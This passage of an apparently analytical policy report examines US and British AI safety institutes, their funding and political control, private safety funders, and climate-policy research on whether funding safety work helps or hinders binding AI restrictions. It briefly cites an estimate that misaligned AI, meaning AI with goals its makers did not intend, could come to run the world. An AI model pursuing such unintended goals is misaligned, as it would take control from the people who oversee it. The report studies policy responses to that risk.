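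So far the local measures are probably too few to slow AI much. They cover 33 of the about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States, or fewer than one in a thousand. Their share of usable sites is higher, because most of the other places lack the power supply for a large data centre, but a company turned away by one Ohio town can often try the next county. A statewide or national moratorium would be much harder to avoid. A count of how many rejected projects companies cancelled and how many they built elsewhere would be better evidence than either side has offered.

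Even a moratorium that reduced the total supply of computing power might not reduce the most dangerous work. Data centres run existing models for customers as well as training new ones, so a company short of capacity might raise prices or limit customers' use before it delayed its next frontier model.

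## How easily has AI safety work been funded?

Since 2024, Congress has funded a federal office that tests advanced AI models. The funding has met little open opposition, but Congress has kept it at $10 million a year. Britain has passed no law on frontier AI, yet it gives its own testing institute about eight times as much. Donors and AI companies fund much of the other research on AI safety, and they can stop without anyone's approval.

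### From safety institute to standards centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation started as the AI Safety Institute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, set it up in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It worked with more than 200 universities, companies and foreign allies on ways to measure AI risks.

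Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, so developers no longer had to report their safety tests, but the AI Safety Institute continued. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main job as more or less unchanged.

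Biden imposed a duty on developers and created a safety institute at about the same time, and Trump kept only the institute. This is some evidence that safety spending outlasts restrictions. But the institute had no power over companies, so keeping it placed no burden on the industry, and Trump's officials could change its priorities.

### Who objects to the money?

Congress funds CAISI through an annual bill that also funds the Justice Department and NASA. The House passed the bill for the 2026 budget year by 397–28 and the Senate by 82–15, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill*. These votes are very weak evidence about support for AI safety, because the bill contained $78 billion and nobody voted on CAISI alone.

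H.R. 9363, a bill by the FRONTIER Act's co-author Jay Obernolte, is a better test. It would establish CAISI in law, making it harder for a president to abolish. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, with $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032.

Some of CAISI's supporters had opposed rules for developers. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had criticised SB 1047, but she said she would have voted to give CAISI even more money. OpenAI, which also opposed the bill, asked policymakers to increase the institute's funding (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report in La Nación). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop's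 *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

The administration had already asked for an increase in its 2027 request, which would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Much of that cut would come from projects that members of Congress had added for their own districts. Excluding those projects, NIST's budget would still fall by 28%, so the administration was proposing to expand CAISI while shrinking most of the agency.

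None of these people had to disappoint a donor or a constituent to support CAISI, which costs each American about three cents a year.

### Why has the budget stayed small?

Nobody had much reason to fight for more CAISI funding either. In the agreement for 2026, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million of it for CAISI, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, so NIST could have given CAISI less than $10 million without defying Congress. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*, the agreement also required the agency to evaluate Chinese as well as American AI, so Congress was adding work although the budget had not grown for two years.

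In ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members asked the committee that writes the spending bills to give CAISI more money in 2027. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes money from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Because the loan covers only two years, it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

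Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because, he said, nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. According to Transformer's sources, another reason was that a House procedural rule barred the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. They also said the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which conflicts with Roll Call's account of the meeting. FedScoop also reports that Obernolte offered the amendment, so he probably did, but the ceiling may well explain why he didn't ask for a vote.

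Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favoured a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. The committee approved $8 million a year less for CAISI than the White House had requested, although its leaders in both parties wanted more. The bill would only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to provide it separately. H.R. 9363 will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it first.

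The Senate's plans for 2027 are no more encouraging. The bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on 12 November would give NIST $1.1 billion, well above Trump's request, but the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, doesn't mention CAISI. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the committee had set no date to debate its bills and that a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's level, so a safety budget can stay flat even if no one opposes an increase, because Congress hasn't finished its other work.

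Two other sums show that the government could afford more. The Senate committee would give $414 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, including those on AI chips. The bureau does much else, but its budget would be about 40 times CAISI's, so enforcing a restriction can get more money than testing models when the purpose is national security. The government also pledged $5 billion to promote the use of AI in scientific research, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). That is 500 times CAISI's annual budget, pledged when overall federal research spending was due to fall.

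### An institute that cannot publish

CAISI has kept its budget but lost much of its independence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The head of NIST took over temporarily, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

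CAISI had published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. In May, the Commerce Department deleted from its website a description of CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing any of its assessments. In August, members of Congress began to ask why.

An office that cannot publish can still warn officials privately, but officials do not have to listen. Transformer found that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In July the White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for agencies to share reports of software vulnerabilities, although Lutnick had told CAISI to study cybersecurity, among other subjects.

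By November CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others expect being closer to the president to bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a better-funded CAISI under tighter political control might be a worse check on developers than the present one.

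None of these changes needed a vote. Congress decides how much CAISI receives, but the administration chooses its director and what it may publish, so anyone who finds its tests inconvenient could interfere with them without cutting its budget. H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, which might also help it recruit. That would protect the institute from abolition more than from interference, unless Congress also gave the director protection from dismissal and the right to publish.

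A California governor who disliked SB 53 could enforce it half-heartedly, but the law would still require developers to publish their frameworks, and outsiders could see whether they had. CAISI's work is easier to stop quietly, because the public does not know which reports it would have released.

### Why Britain's institute did better

The British government set up an AI taskforce in 2023 with £100 million. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, as Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, hosted an international summit on AI safety. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the institute, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) to stress national security and crime. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months later, but the British institute did not suffer a loss of influence similar to the American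 one's.

Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press reports that AISI has eight times CAISI's funding. The funding figures differ because Transformer counts CAISI's loan and the Associated Press does not, but both imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year.

AISI has no more legal power over developers than CAISI, and it depends on companies to let it test their models, but it seems to get more out of that access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, each company published a report that listed several vulnerabilities AISI had found and none from CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because companies choose what to include in these reports and CAISI may have privately told officials about problems.

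Part of the explanation is that Britain has fewer veto points, so hardly anyone can stop a prime minister who wants a safety institute. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can count on passing its budget, and it sets departments' spending for several years at a time. AISI's staff also have influential contacts in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Nobody at CAISI appears to have had similar access when the White House was deciding what to do about Mythos.

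Britain's position in the industry probably matters too. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but American companies build most of the other models that AISI tests. Britain would find it hard to regulate those companies on its own, so technical expertise is one of the few ways its ministers can influence them. An American president has many other ways to influence them, and also has more domestic companies that might complain about an unfavourable finding.

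These explanations all predict a well-funded British institute, so we cannot tell from its success which matters most. But the British case shows that a change of governing party does not have to weaken an institute, and that a budget several times CAISI's is politically possible.

Britain is also one of the clearest examples of a government finding it easier to fund AI safety work than to regulate AI companies. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By December 2026 it had kept funding AISI but had passed no such law, despite its large majority. Domestic lobbying was one obstacle, but The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers had also delayed the law partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. That administration objects to foreign rules on American companies but not to foreign institutes that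 test those companies' models by agreement.

### Who pays for research?

Institutes mostly test models that companies have already built. Donors, public agencies and the companies themselves fund research on how to build safer ones. The table lists some of the largest commitments they have announced, with the two institutes for comparison.

| Funder or programme | Amount | What it covers | Who decides |
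|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10m a year, plus a $10m loan over two years | Model testing, standards | Congress and the Commerce Department |
| AISI | $80m–90m a year | Model testing, research | British ministers |
| The Alignment Project | £27m in total by February 2026 | Grants for research on controlling AI | AISI, with partners |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m over several years | Mathematical proofs that a system is safe | A British research agency |
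| Coefficient Giving | About $40m in one 2025 call for proposals | Technical safety research | A private funder |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn, with no deadline | Health and "AI resilience" | The foundation's board |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been the leading private funder of AI safety. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its single call for proposals in 2025, which needed no legislative approval, offered four times as much as Congress gives CAISI in a year.

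Private funding can also disappear, and has done so more suddenly than any appropriation for CAISI. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund became a major source of AI safety grants in 2022. When his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger donor than any other. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, but it did not say how it would divide the money between them. If one-twentieth went to technical safety research, that would be $1.25 billion. The term "resilience" could also cover ordinary cybersecurity, which OpenAI's customers need anyway. The foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so it would have the most to give when the company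 was growing fastest, and it could lose much of that wealth if regulators or an accident held the company back.

Public research programmes are smaller but often attract private partners. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023, and Open Philanthropy funded part of it.

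The NSF's general budget may matter more to American academics than any special programme. Trump asked Congress to cut it by 57% for 2026, but Congress gave the agency $8.8 billion, slightly less than the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. For 2027 he asked for a cut of nearly 55%. The House bill would cut the budget by 20%, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), while the Senate bill would again provide $8.8 billion.

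This fits Stigler's remark that the education industry was skilled at getting public money. Universities in every state depend on the NSF, and they have defended a budget 880 times CAISI's against a president who wanted to halve it. Safety researchers would probably do better as one of many groups in that coalition than as a separate cause. A companion to H.R. 9363 may show how this could work. On the same day, the House science committee voted 29–0 to make permanent a programme that gives academics computing power, which Obernolte said they needed to develop "safe and trustworthy AI".

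AI companies employ many of the leading safety researchers but do not publish comparable safety budgets. The best-known funding promise, and one of the largest, came from OpenAI. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, that would work out how to control systems smarter than people. The company dissolved the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power.

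### Why there is no reliable total

No government publishes a total for AI safety spending, and the amounts in the table cannot be added up to produce one, because some are annual and others cover several years. The Alignment Project's £27 million also includes contributions from other funders, such as ARIA, so a sum would count some money twice. The largest amount, the OpenAI Foundation's, is partly for medicine.

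The definition of safety work makes even more difference. A narrow count might include only research on keeping very capable systems under human control, while a broad one might add cybersecurity, protection against biased decisions, and companies' work to stop chatbots from insulting customers. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University used a fairly broad definition when it estimated in 2024 that safety accounted for about 2% of research articles on AI. That estimate counted articles rather than dollars, and companies leave much of their work unpublished.

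### Safety money beside industry investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and their equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget roughly every seven minutes. Even if worldwide spending on safety were $1 billion, a deliberately round figure, they would be investing 725 times as much.

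The comparison does not show that safety is underfunded. Most of the $725 billion buys buildings and chips, while safety research mainly needs people. The data centres also run search engines, advertising and cloud services, so much of the investment does nothing to make AI more dangerous. Some of the computers will run safety experiments, which the comparison does not count as safety spending. How much should be spent on safety depends on what another dollar of research would achieve.

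Cost is a weak excuse for underfunding AI safety work. One-thousandth of the four companies' planned investment would be $725 million, about eight times AISI's annual budget. A levy of that size would barely affect the companies' plans, although it would count as a restriction. Safety institutes also struggle to hire, partly because companies with this much to invest can easily outbid a government for a few hundred specialists.

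### Can the field use more money?

Kratsios also told Congress that the people who can test frontier models could earn far more in the private sector, so he wanted CAISI to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". H.R. 9363 would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew that amendment too.

A shortage of experts limits what more money can do in the short run, since doubling a budget might only raise their salaries or move them from one safety group to another. But AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff on almost six times the money, which suggests that a government can hire many more specialists if it pays for them, though at nearly twice the cost per head. Grants can also increase the number of experts by paying for doctorates or for computing power that academics could not otherwise afford.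 CAISI's trouble keeping a director had little to do with money. The White House removed Burns, which would give any later candidate reason to hesitate.

A second worry is that donors and AI companies decide what researchers study. A company that pays for safety research has little reason to fund work that might show its main product should not exist. Companies can also hire outside evaluators, limit what those evaluators see and replace any who object. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are encouraged to arrange their own. The problem is milder in philanthropy, but a few people at one organisation can still make a whole line of research fashionable. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, one of the few outlets that cover CAISI in detail.

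Public money would not remove this influence, since governments have aims of their own. In its 2027 budget request, the administration justified CAISI's funding increase first as a way to speed up innovation and help American companies dominate foreign markets, and only then as a way to test for cyber and biological threats. Having several funders with different aims would be a better protection. The Alignment Project partly achieves this, because companies contribute but a public institute runs the programme.

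One objection to funding safety research is that some of it makes AI more powerful. Paul Christiano, now CAISI's head of AI safety, helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He and his colleagues wanted AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI then used the method to turn a clumsy text generator into ChatGPT, whose success started the present AI race. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) also found that scores on many supposed safety tests rise almost automatically as models become more capable. A funder that rewarded progress on those tests would be paying for ordinary AI development.

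Defenders of such research reply that companies would have found the method anyway. That is plausible, but finding it sooner still speeds up the race. They also argue that a powerful model is safer if it follows instructions. This is right about accidents but weaker about misuse, since the model would also follow a criminal's instructions. Funders can reduce the problem by favouring work that is less likely to help developers build stronger models, such as protecting model weights from theft or testing for dangerous abilities.

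Safety research that also improves products appeals to companies and to politicians who want growth, but tests that might delay a release do not. The safety budget that is easiest to pass may therefore also do a good deal to speed up AI development.

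## Does progress on restriction or on safety funding help or hurt the other?

A safety budget is worth more if it makes a binding law easier to pass, and less if it gives legislators an excuse not to pass one. There is little direct evidence about AI, but researchers have studied a similar choice in climate policy, where governments can tax carbon or pay for clean energy.

Two policies can work well together and still compete for political support. For example, a carbon tax and a research subsidy may cut emissions more cheaply as a pair, even if the subsidy makes legislators less willing to vote for the tax.

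### How each could help the other

A testing law has to specify which tests developers must run and who will judge the results. A safety institute can supply both. In 2024 several California Democrats in Congress complained that SB 1047 relied on guidance that did not exist. An institute that had already written the guidance would have met that objection. If an institute has trained staff, a legislature also doesn't need to create a new agency, which Wiener proposed in SB 1047 before he dropped the idea.

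Safety funding can also create supporters for a law. Researchers who depend on grants have a reason to organise, and those who have tested a model make better witnesses than campaigners. But they can only help if they are free to speak, and in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

Restrictions could in turn increase the demand for safety research, because a developer that must pass a test will pay someone to find out how. The car industry offers some evidence. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al.) uses patents from 80 countries and finds that firms invent more clean technology and less dirty technology when they face higher fuel prices, including taxes. The current state AI laws give developers a weaker incentive, because a developer that invents a stricter test under SB 53 mostly gives itself another test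 to pass, whereas a carmaker can sell a more efficient engine.

### How each could hurt the other

A legislator who doesn't want to require audits can vote for a testing institute and tell worried voters that experts are dealing with the problem. The institute's officials might not contradict him. CAISI and Britain's AISI both need permission from AI companies to test their models, so their officials have a reason to stay quiet about a law the companies oppose.

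A failed campaign for a ban could damage milder proposals, such as audits, if opponents persuade people that these are the first step towards a ban. A pause could also obstruct safety research. The Sanders-Casar bill would stop anyone from fine-tuning a covered model until the pause ended, and researchers often fine-tune models to test whether a safety method works.

### Does a mild measure weaken support for a strong one?

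Researchers tested this in six experiments with carbon taxes and "nudges", which steer people's choices without forcing them. In the first, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton or do nothing. The other half could also adopt a nudge that signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second, even though the second group could choose both policies.

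| What the researchers compared | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Same, with 800 people across this row and the next | 72% | 63% |
| Same, stressing what the tax would cost people | 46% | 38% |
| Costly carbon tax with a green-energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Costly carbon tax with a retirement-savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
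| Carbon tax, asked about before or after the nudge | 61% | 43% |
| Same, among graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. The retirement nudge did not affect support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. More than half of the graduates had held jobs that influenced public policy, so their answers are the most relevant to legislatures. Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

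The researchers also found a remedy, which was to tell people that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions. This raised support for the tax from 60% to 72% and hardly changed support for the nudge. Campaigners might therefore be able to back a safety institute without weakening the case for a law, as long as they say plainly that the institute cannot stop a dangerous release.

The effect may be smaller for AI. The researchers attributed it to people's hope of solving a problem painlessly, and a carbon tax would have raised the participants' own bills. An audit law mainly costs a few companies money, so voters have less reason to choose research instead, though legislators who rely on those companies' donations have more. The participants had also read about the nudge minutes before they chose, whereas few voters are likely to have heard of CAISI.

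Companies' voluntary promises can also reduce the demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which learning that companies had joined a fairly modest environmental programme made voters, environmental activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. Malhotra explains in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2019) that firms may use such programmes to signal that they are solving the problem themselves.

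The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In an earlier version of the paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported the effect only when nearly all companies did. The White House Accord of September 2026 comes close to that condition because it covers most of the leading American developers. These experiments are therefore a better guide to the accord, or to a company's own safety team, than to a government budget. They suggest that an industry-wide promise could do more to delay a law than one company's promise.

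Surveys about AI have asked related questions but do not settle whether progress on restriction or on safety funding helps or hurts the other. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to choose between pairs of proposed regulations that differ in whether they aim at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms write them, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. The proposals do not vary in public funding for research, so the choices cannot show whether funding reduces support for rules. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) presented the 2023 pause proposal to people in its supporters' terms and in its critics' terms, which tests the effect of wording.

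*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's views on whether the European Union already regulated AI appropriately were among the best predictors of whether they supported legal requirements. This suggests that a well-publicised institute could change those views, and so change the demand for a law. But the finding is a correlation in survey answers, and general trust in government might explain both views.

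### Can subsidies build support for limits?

In a 2015 article in *Science*, *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, the political scientist Jonas Meckling and three co-authors argued that mild measures make strict ones easier to pass. They started from the problem Olson described, that the few firms a carbon price hurts are well organised and often defeat it. But support for renewable energy creates solar and wind companies that profit when fossil fuels become more expensive, and these companies then lobby for a carbon price.

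Their main figure covers the 54 countries, states and other places that had adopted carbon pricing by 2013. According to Grist's *Want a global carbon price*, nearly two-thirds of them had first adopted one of two renewable-energy policies. One required a minimum share of electricity to come from renewable sources, and the other let households and companies sell renewable power to the grid.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because it counts only places that ended up with a carbon price. If two-thirds of the places without one had also supported renewables, the data would show no link between that support and carbon pricing. Some of the policies counted as incentives were also mild restrictions, because they required electricity companies to get a minimum share of their power from renewables.

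California shows the mechanism more directly. Meckling's co-author Biber (2013) traces how decades of state energy policy created interest groups that favoured stricter carbon limits and resisted repeal. In 2010 these groups helped to defeat Proposition 23, a ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law. E&E News' *Incentives to use more clean energy work best* reports that Meckling thinks a lack of strong local policies may explain why plans for carbon trading failed in Australia and in the US Congress.

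Dan Farber, an environmental lawyer at Berkeley, finds the argument very plausible in Legal Planet's *Building Climate Coalitions* but is less sure how strong the effect is. He points out that fossil fuel companies can anticipate it too. They have made sure that Congress must vote often to extend renewable subsidies, though this may have backfired by forcing renewable firms to maintain their lobbying networks.

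AI safety has no obvious equivalent of the solar industry, which gains customers when coal becomes more expensive. Safety researchers gain nothing directly when a developer has to delay a model. Many of them work for developers, and others depend on developers for models, computing power or money. CAISI needs its budget renewed every year, but its staff are civil servants who can't campaign for it as a solar company can.

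Auditors are a closer match, because an audit law brings them customers and a stricter law brings them more. But their business grows mainly from legal requirements, not research grants. If Meckling's argument applies to AI, Illinois's audit requirement may do more to build a coalition for stricter rules than a larger budget for CAISI would.

### Why the best climate policy uses both

Even if taxes and subsidies compete for votes, a government may need both. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, show why with a model of an economy that uses a clean input *C* and a dirty input *D*, such as wind power and coal. Total output is

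*Y* = (*C*^*r* + *D*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (ε − 1)/ε.

The number ε measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ε is very large, *r* is close to 1 and output is roughly *C* + *D*, so wind can replace coal almost unit for unit. When ε is below 1, the economy needs both.

Scientists in the model choose whether to improve coal or wind technology, and each improvement builds on earlier ones. Coal starts with better technology and a larger market, so scientists keep working on it, and without government action the economy heads for environmental disaster. Polluters ignore the damage they do now, and scientists ignore how much their work on wind would help later scientists. A carbon tax is the best way to deal with the pollution, and a research subsidy is the best way to redirect the research.

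A carbon tax alone can both cut emissions and redirect research, but it has to be much higher than a tax combined with a research subsidy. With ε at 10 and future welfare discounted at 1.5% a year, it would have to start 40 times higher, a ratio that is so large because the tax in the combined policy is very low in this case. With the same ε and a discount rate of 0.1%, waiting ten years to act does as much harm as cutting consumption by 8.5% in every period. If clean technology can replace dirty technology easily enough, both the tax and the subsidy can be temporary, since scientists will eventually prefer clean technology without being paid to.

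The general reasoning also applies to AI. A developer would not suffer all the harm from a disaster it caused, which is a reason for restrictions. It also cannot keep all the benefit of a safety discovery that its rivals can copy, which is a reason for public funding.

The climate model's numbers do not apply to AI, and neither does its prediction that intervention can be temporary. Wind power replaces coal, but safety research often improves the same model that creates the danger, as the training method behind ChatGPT did. Subsidies for that kind of research could attract more money to powerful models. In the climate model, if clean and dirty inputs depend on each other, only an end to long-run growth prevents disaster. That conclusion would be too gloomy for AI, because safety research can make a powerful model less dangerous, while a better wind turbine does not make coal cleaner. Governments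 also lack a unit of AI danger that they could tax the way they can tax a ton of carbon.

### Do radical demands help moderates?

The more extreme part of a movement, which sociologists call its radical flank, might make moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look unreasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change.

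Participants in the climate experiment first read about a group called Climate Action Today. The researchers varied its agenda and its tactics separately. Some participants read that the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, while others read that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The group's members were described as either marching peacefully or damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

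Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 on a 100-point scale when the first group used violent tactics and 69.3 when the first group marched peacefully. The effect was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and it was similar in size in the animal rights experiment. Giving the first group a radical agenda did not significantly change support for the moderates in either experiment.

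Campaigns for an AI pause mostly combine a radical demand with peaceful methods, such as letters and bills. The results therefore give little reason to expect that these campaigns will help moderate safety groups or make people think worse of them. Tactics that help a group also may not build support for a law. In the climate experiment, the violent tactics that helped the moderate group did not change support for climate policies.

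Moderates may benefit less in real politics than in the study. Simpson and colleagues note that their participants read about both groups in quick succession, which probably sharpened the contrast. They also warn that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents convinced people that the two groups were the same. Marc Andreessen attempted something like this with his broad label "doomers". Moderates can try to distinguish themselves, as Brendan Steinhauser did when he withheld full support from the superintelligence ban.

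Other experiments give mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had 485 people read about a protest over sustainable food at a British university and 455 read about opponents of fracking in the United States. A radical flank raised support for moderates in the British case and lowered support for the radicals in the American case. Stanford GSB describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. Violence might therefore help a moderate group but harm the wider movement, which makes it a poor strategy even apart from the moral objection.

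### Did CAISI help the federal bills?

Lawmakers have tried to build on CAISI. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, according to Transformer. The draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing and overseeing the organisations that audit frontier models. CAISI was an obvious choice for that work because it already tests models.

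CAISI existed before the draft, but that doesn't show that it led to the draft or won it any votes. The sponsors could have proposed a new office, as Sanders and Casar did. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier laws without their own testing institutes. Transformer attributes Congress's growing interest to worries about cybersecurity and the confused federal response to Anthropic's Mythos model, both of which would have existed without CAISI.

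There are also signs that Congress could pass safety funding without restrictions. After Democrats objected to the draft's preemption clause, its sponsors tried to pass some of its provisions separately. The bill to fund CAISI and establish it in law, H.R. 9363, then won unanimous approval in committee, helped by members who might never vote for audits. If it passed alone, supporters of audits could no longer use its popularity to help pass audits, which are unpopular. H.R. 9363 also orders a study of whether CAISI should have more authority. That study could lead to a stronger law, or give Congress a reason to delay one until the results are in.

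### Did Britain's institute replace a law?

Britain has a well-funded institute and no frontier AI law, as one would expect if funding had served as political cover, but British governments avoided regulating AI developers long before the institute existed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this reluctance back to 2016, when a parliamentary committee decided that further study should come before regulation. By 2022 the government's policy was to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. It set up the institute a year later, after ChatGPT raised doubts about that policy.

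Labour then promised binding rules in 2024, when the institute was already running. The party would have had little reason to do so if the institute's existence had satisfied politicians. The institute might still have made the promise easier to break, since ministers could point to its work when critics asked what they were doing. But lobbying and the wish to stay aligned with the Trump administration would be enough to explain the delay.

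The cover argument would be more convincing if ministers had privately dropped the bill because the institute made it seem unnecessary, and weaker if the institute's findings had persuaded them to keep drafting. Ritchie and colleagues, who work at an AI governance research centre, see no conflict between the two approaches and recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI.

### Did pause demands help or harm audit laws?

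The best evidence of harm comes from the 2023 pause letter, which helped provoke Andreessen's June essay. His firm later led the campaign against Wiener's SB 1047, which included audits but no pause. The letter probably made it easier to portray the bill as extreme, but the firm had large investments in AI and so had good reason to fight the bill anyway.

Demands for hard limits on AI did not visibly hurt the push for audits in Illinois. Campaigners called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, and Sanders proposed his data-centre moratorium the following March. In May the Illinois House voted 110–0 to require audits. The demands may have helped by making audits look moderate, but legislators could just as easily have supported audits because they were cheap and popular. The Sanders-Casar bill came four months after the vote, so it cannot have affected the result.

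That bill could have influenced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan made stricter in November. But Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and two months of warnings from inside the AI industry had come before that, so it is impossible to tell from the timing whether the call for a ban made any difference.

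## Should political acceptability decide which approach to pursue?

People who want to reduce AI risks have limited money and time, and they must decide what to support before anyone knows whether safety spending helps or hinders restrictions. Some would support whatever measures can pass now. Others would push for measures strong enough to prevent a catastrophe, because campaigning can change what can pass. Still others would do both and divide the work.

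### Do what can pass now

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted a pause but worked on something milder. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that the world would pause at once if the choice were his. He put the chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) would run the world at between 10% and 90% if developers built it soon and in roughly the current way. His ideal pause would be global and would also cover new training algorithms and the production of the most useful chips.

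Yet he spent much of his time promoting responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stop building stronger models if certain conditions arise. He did so because they could attract a broad coalition. Some people think the danger is far-fetched, some expect developers to solve the problems as they go, and some worry more about losing America's lead. Few of them would support an immediate pause, but he thought they could all agree that some discoveries would justify one. He also expected good rules to be very hard to design, so he wanted companies to try a rough version and learn from its faults.

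Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest through her in both Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a reason to check his argument against later events, though they can test only part of it. He saw a risk that governments would merely write the companies' policies into law, and SB 53 came close to doing that. But he also predicted that politicians who wanted more would use the policies as a minimum, and Illinois then added audits.

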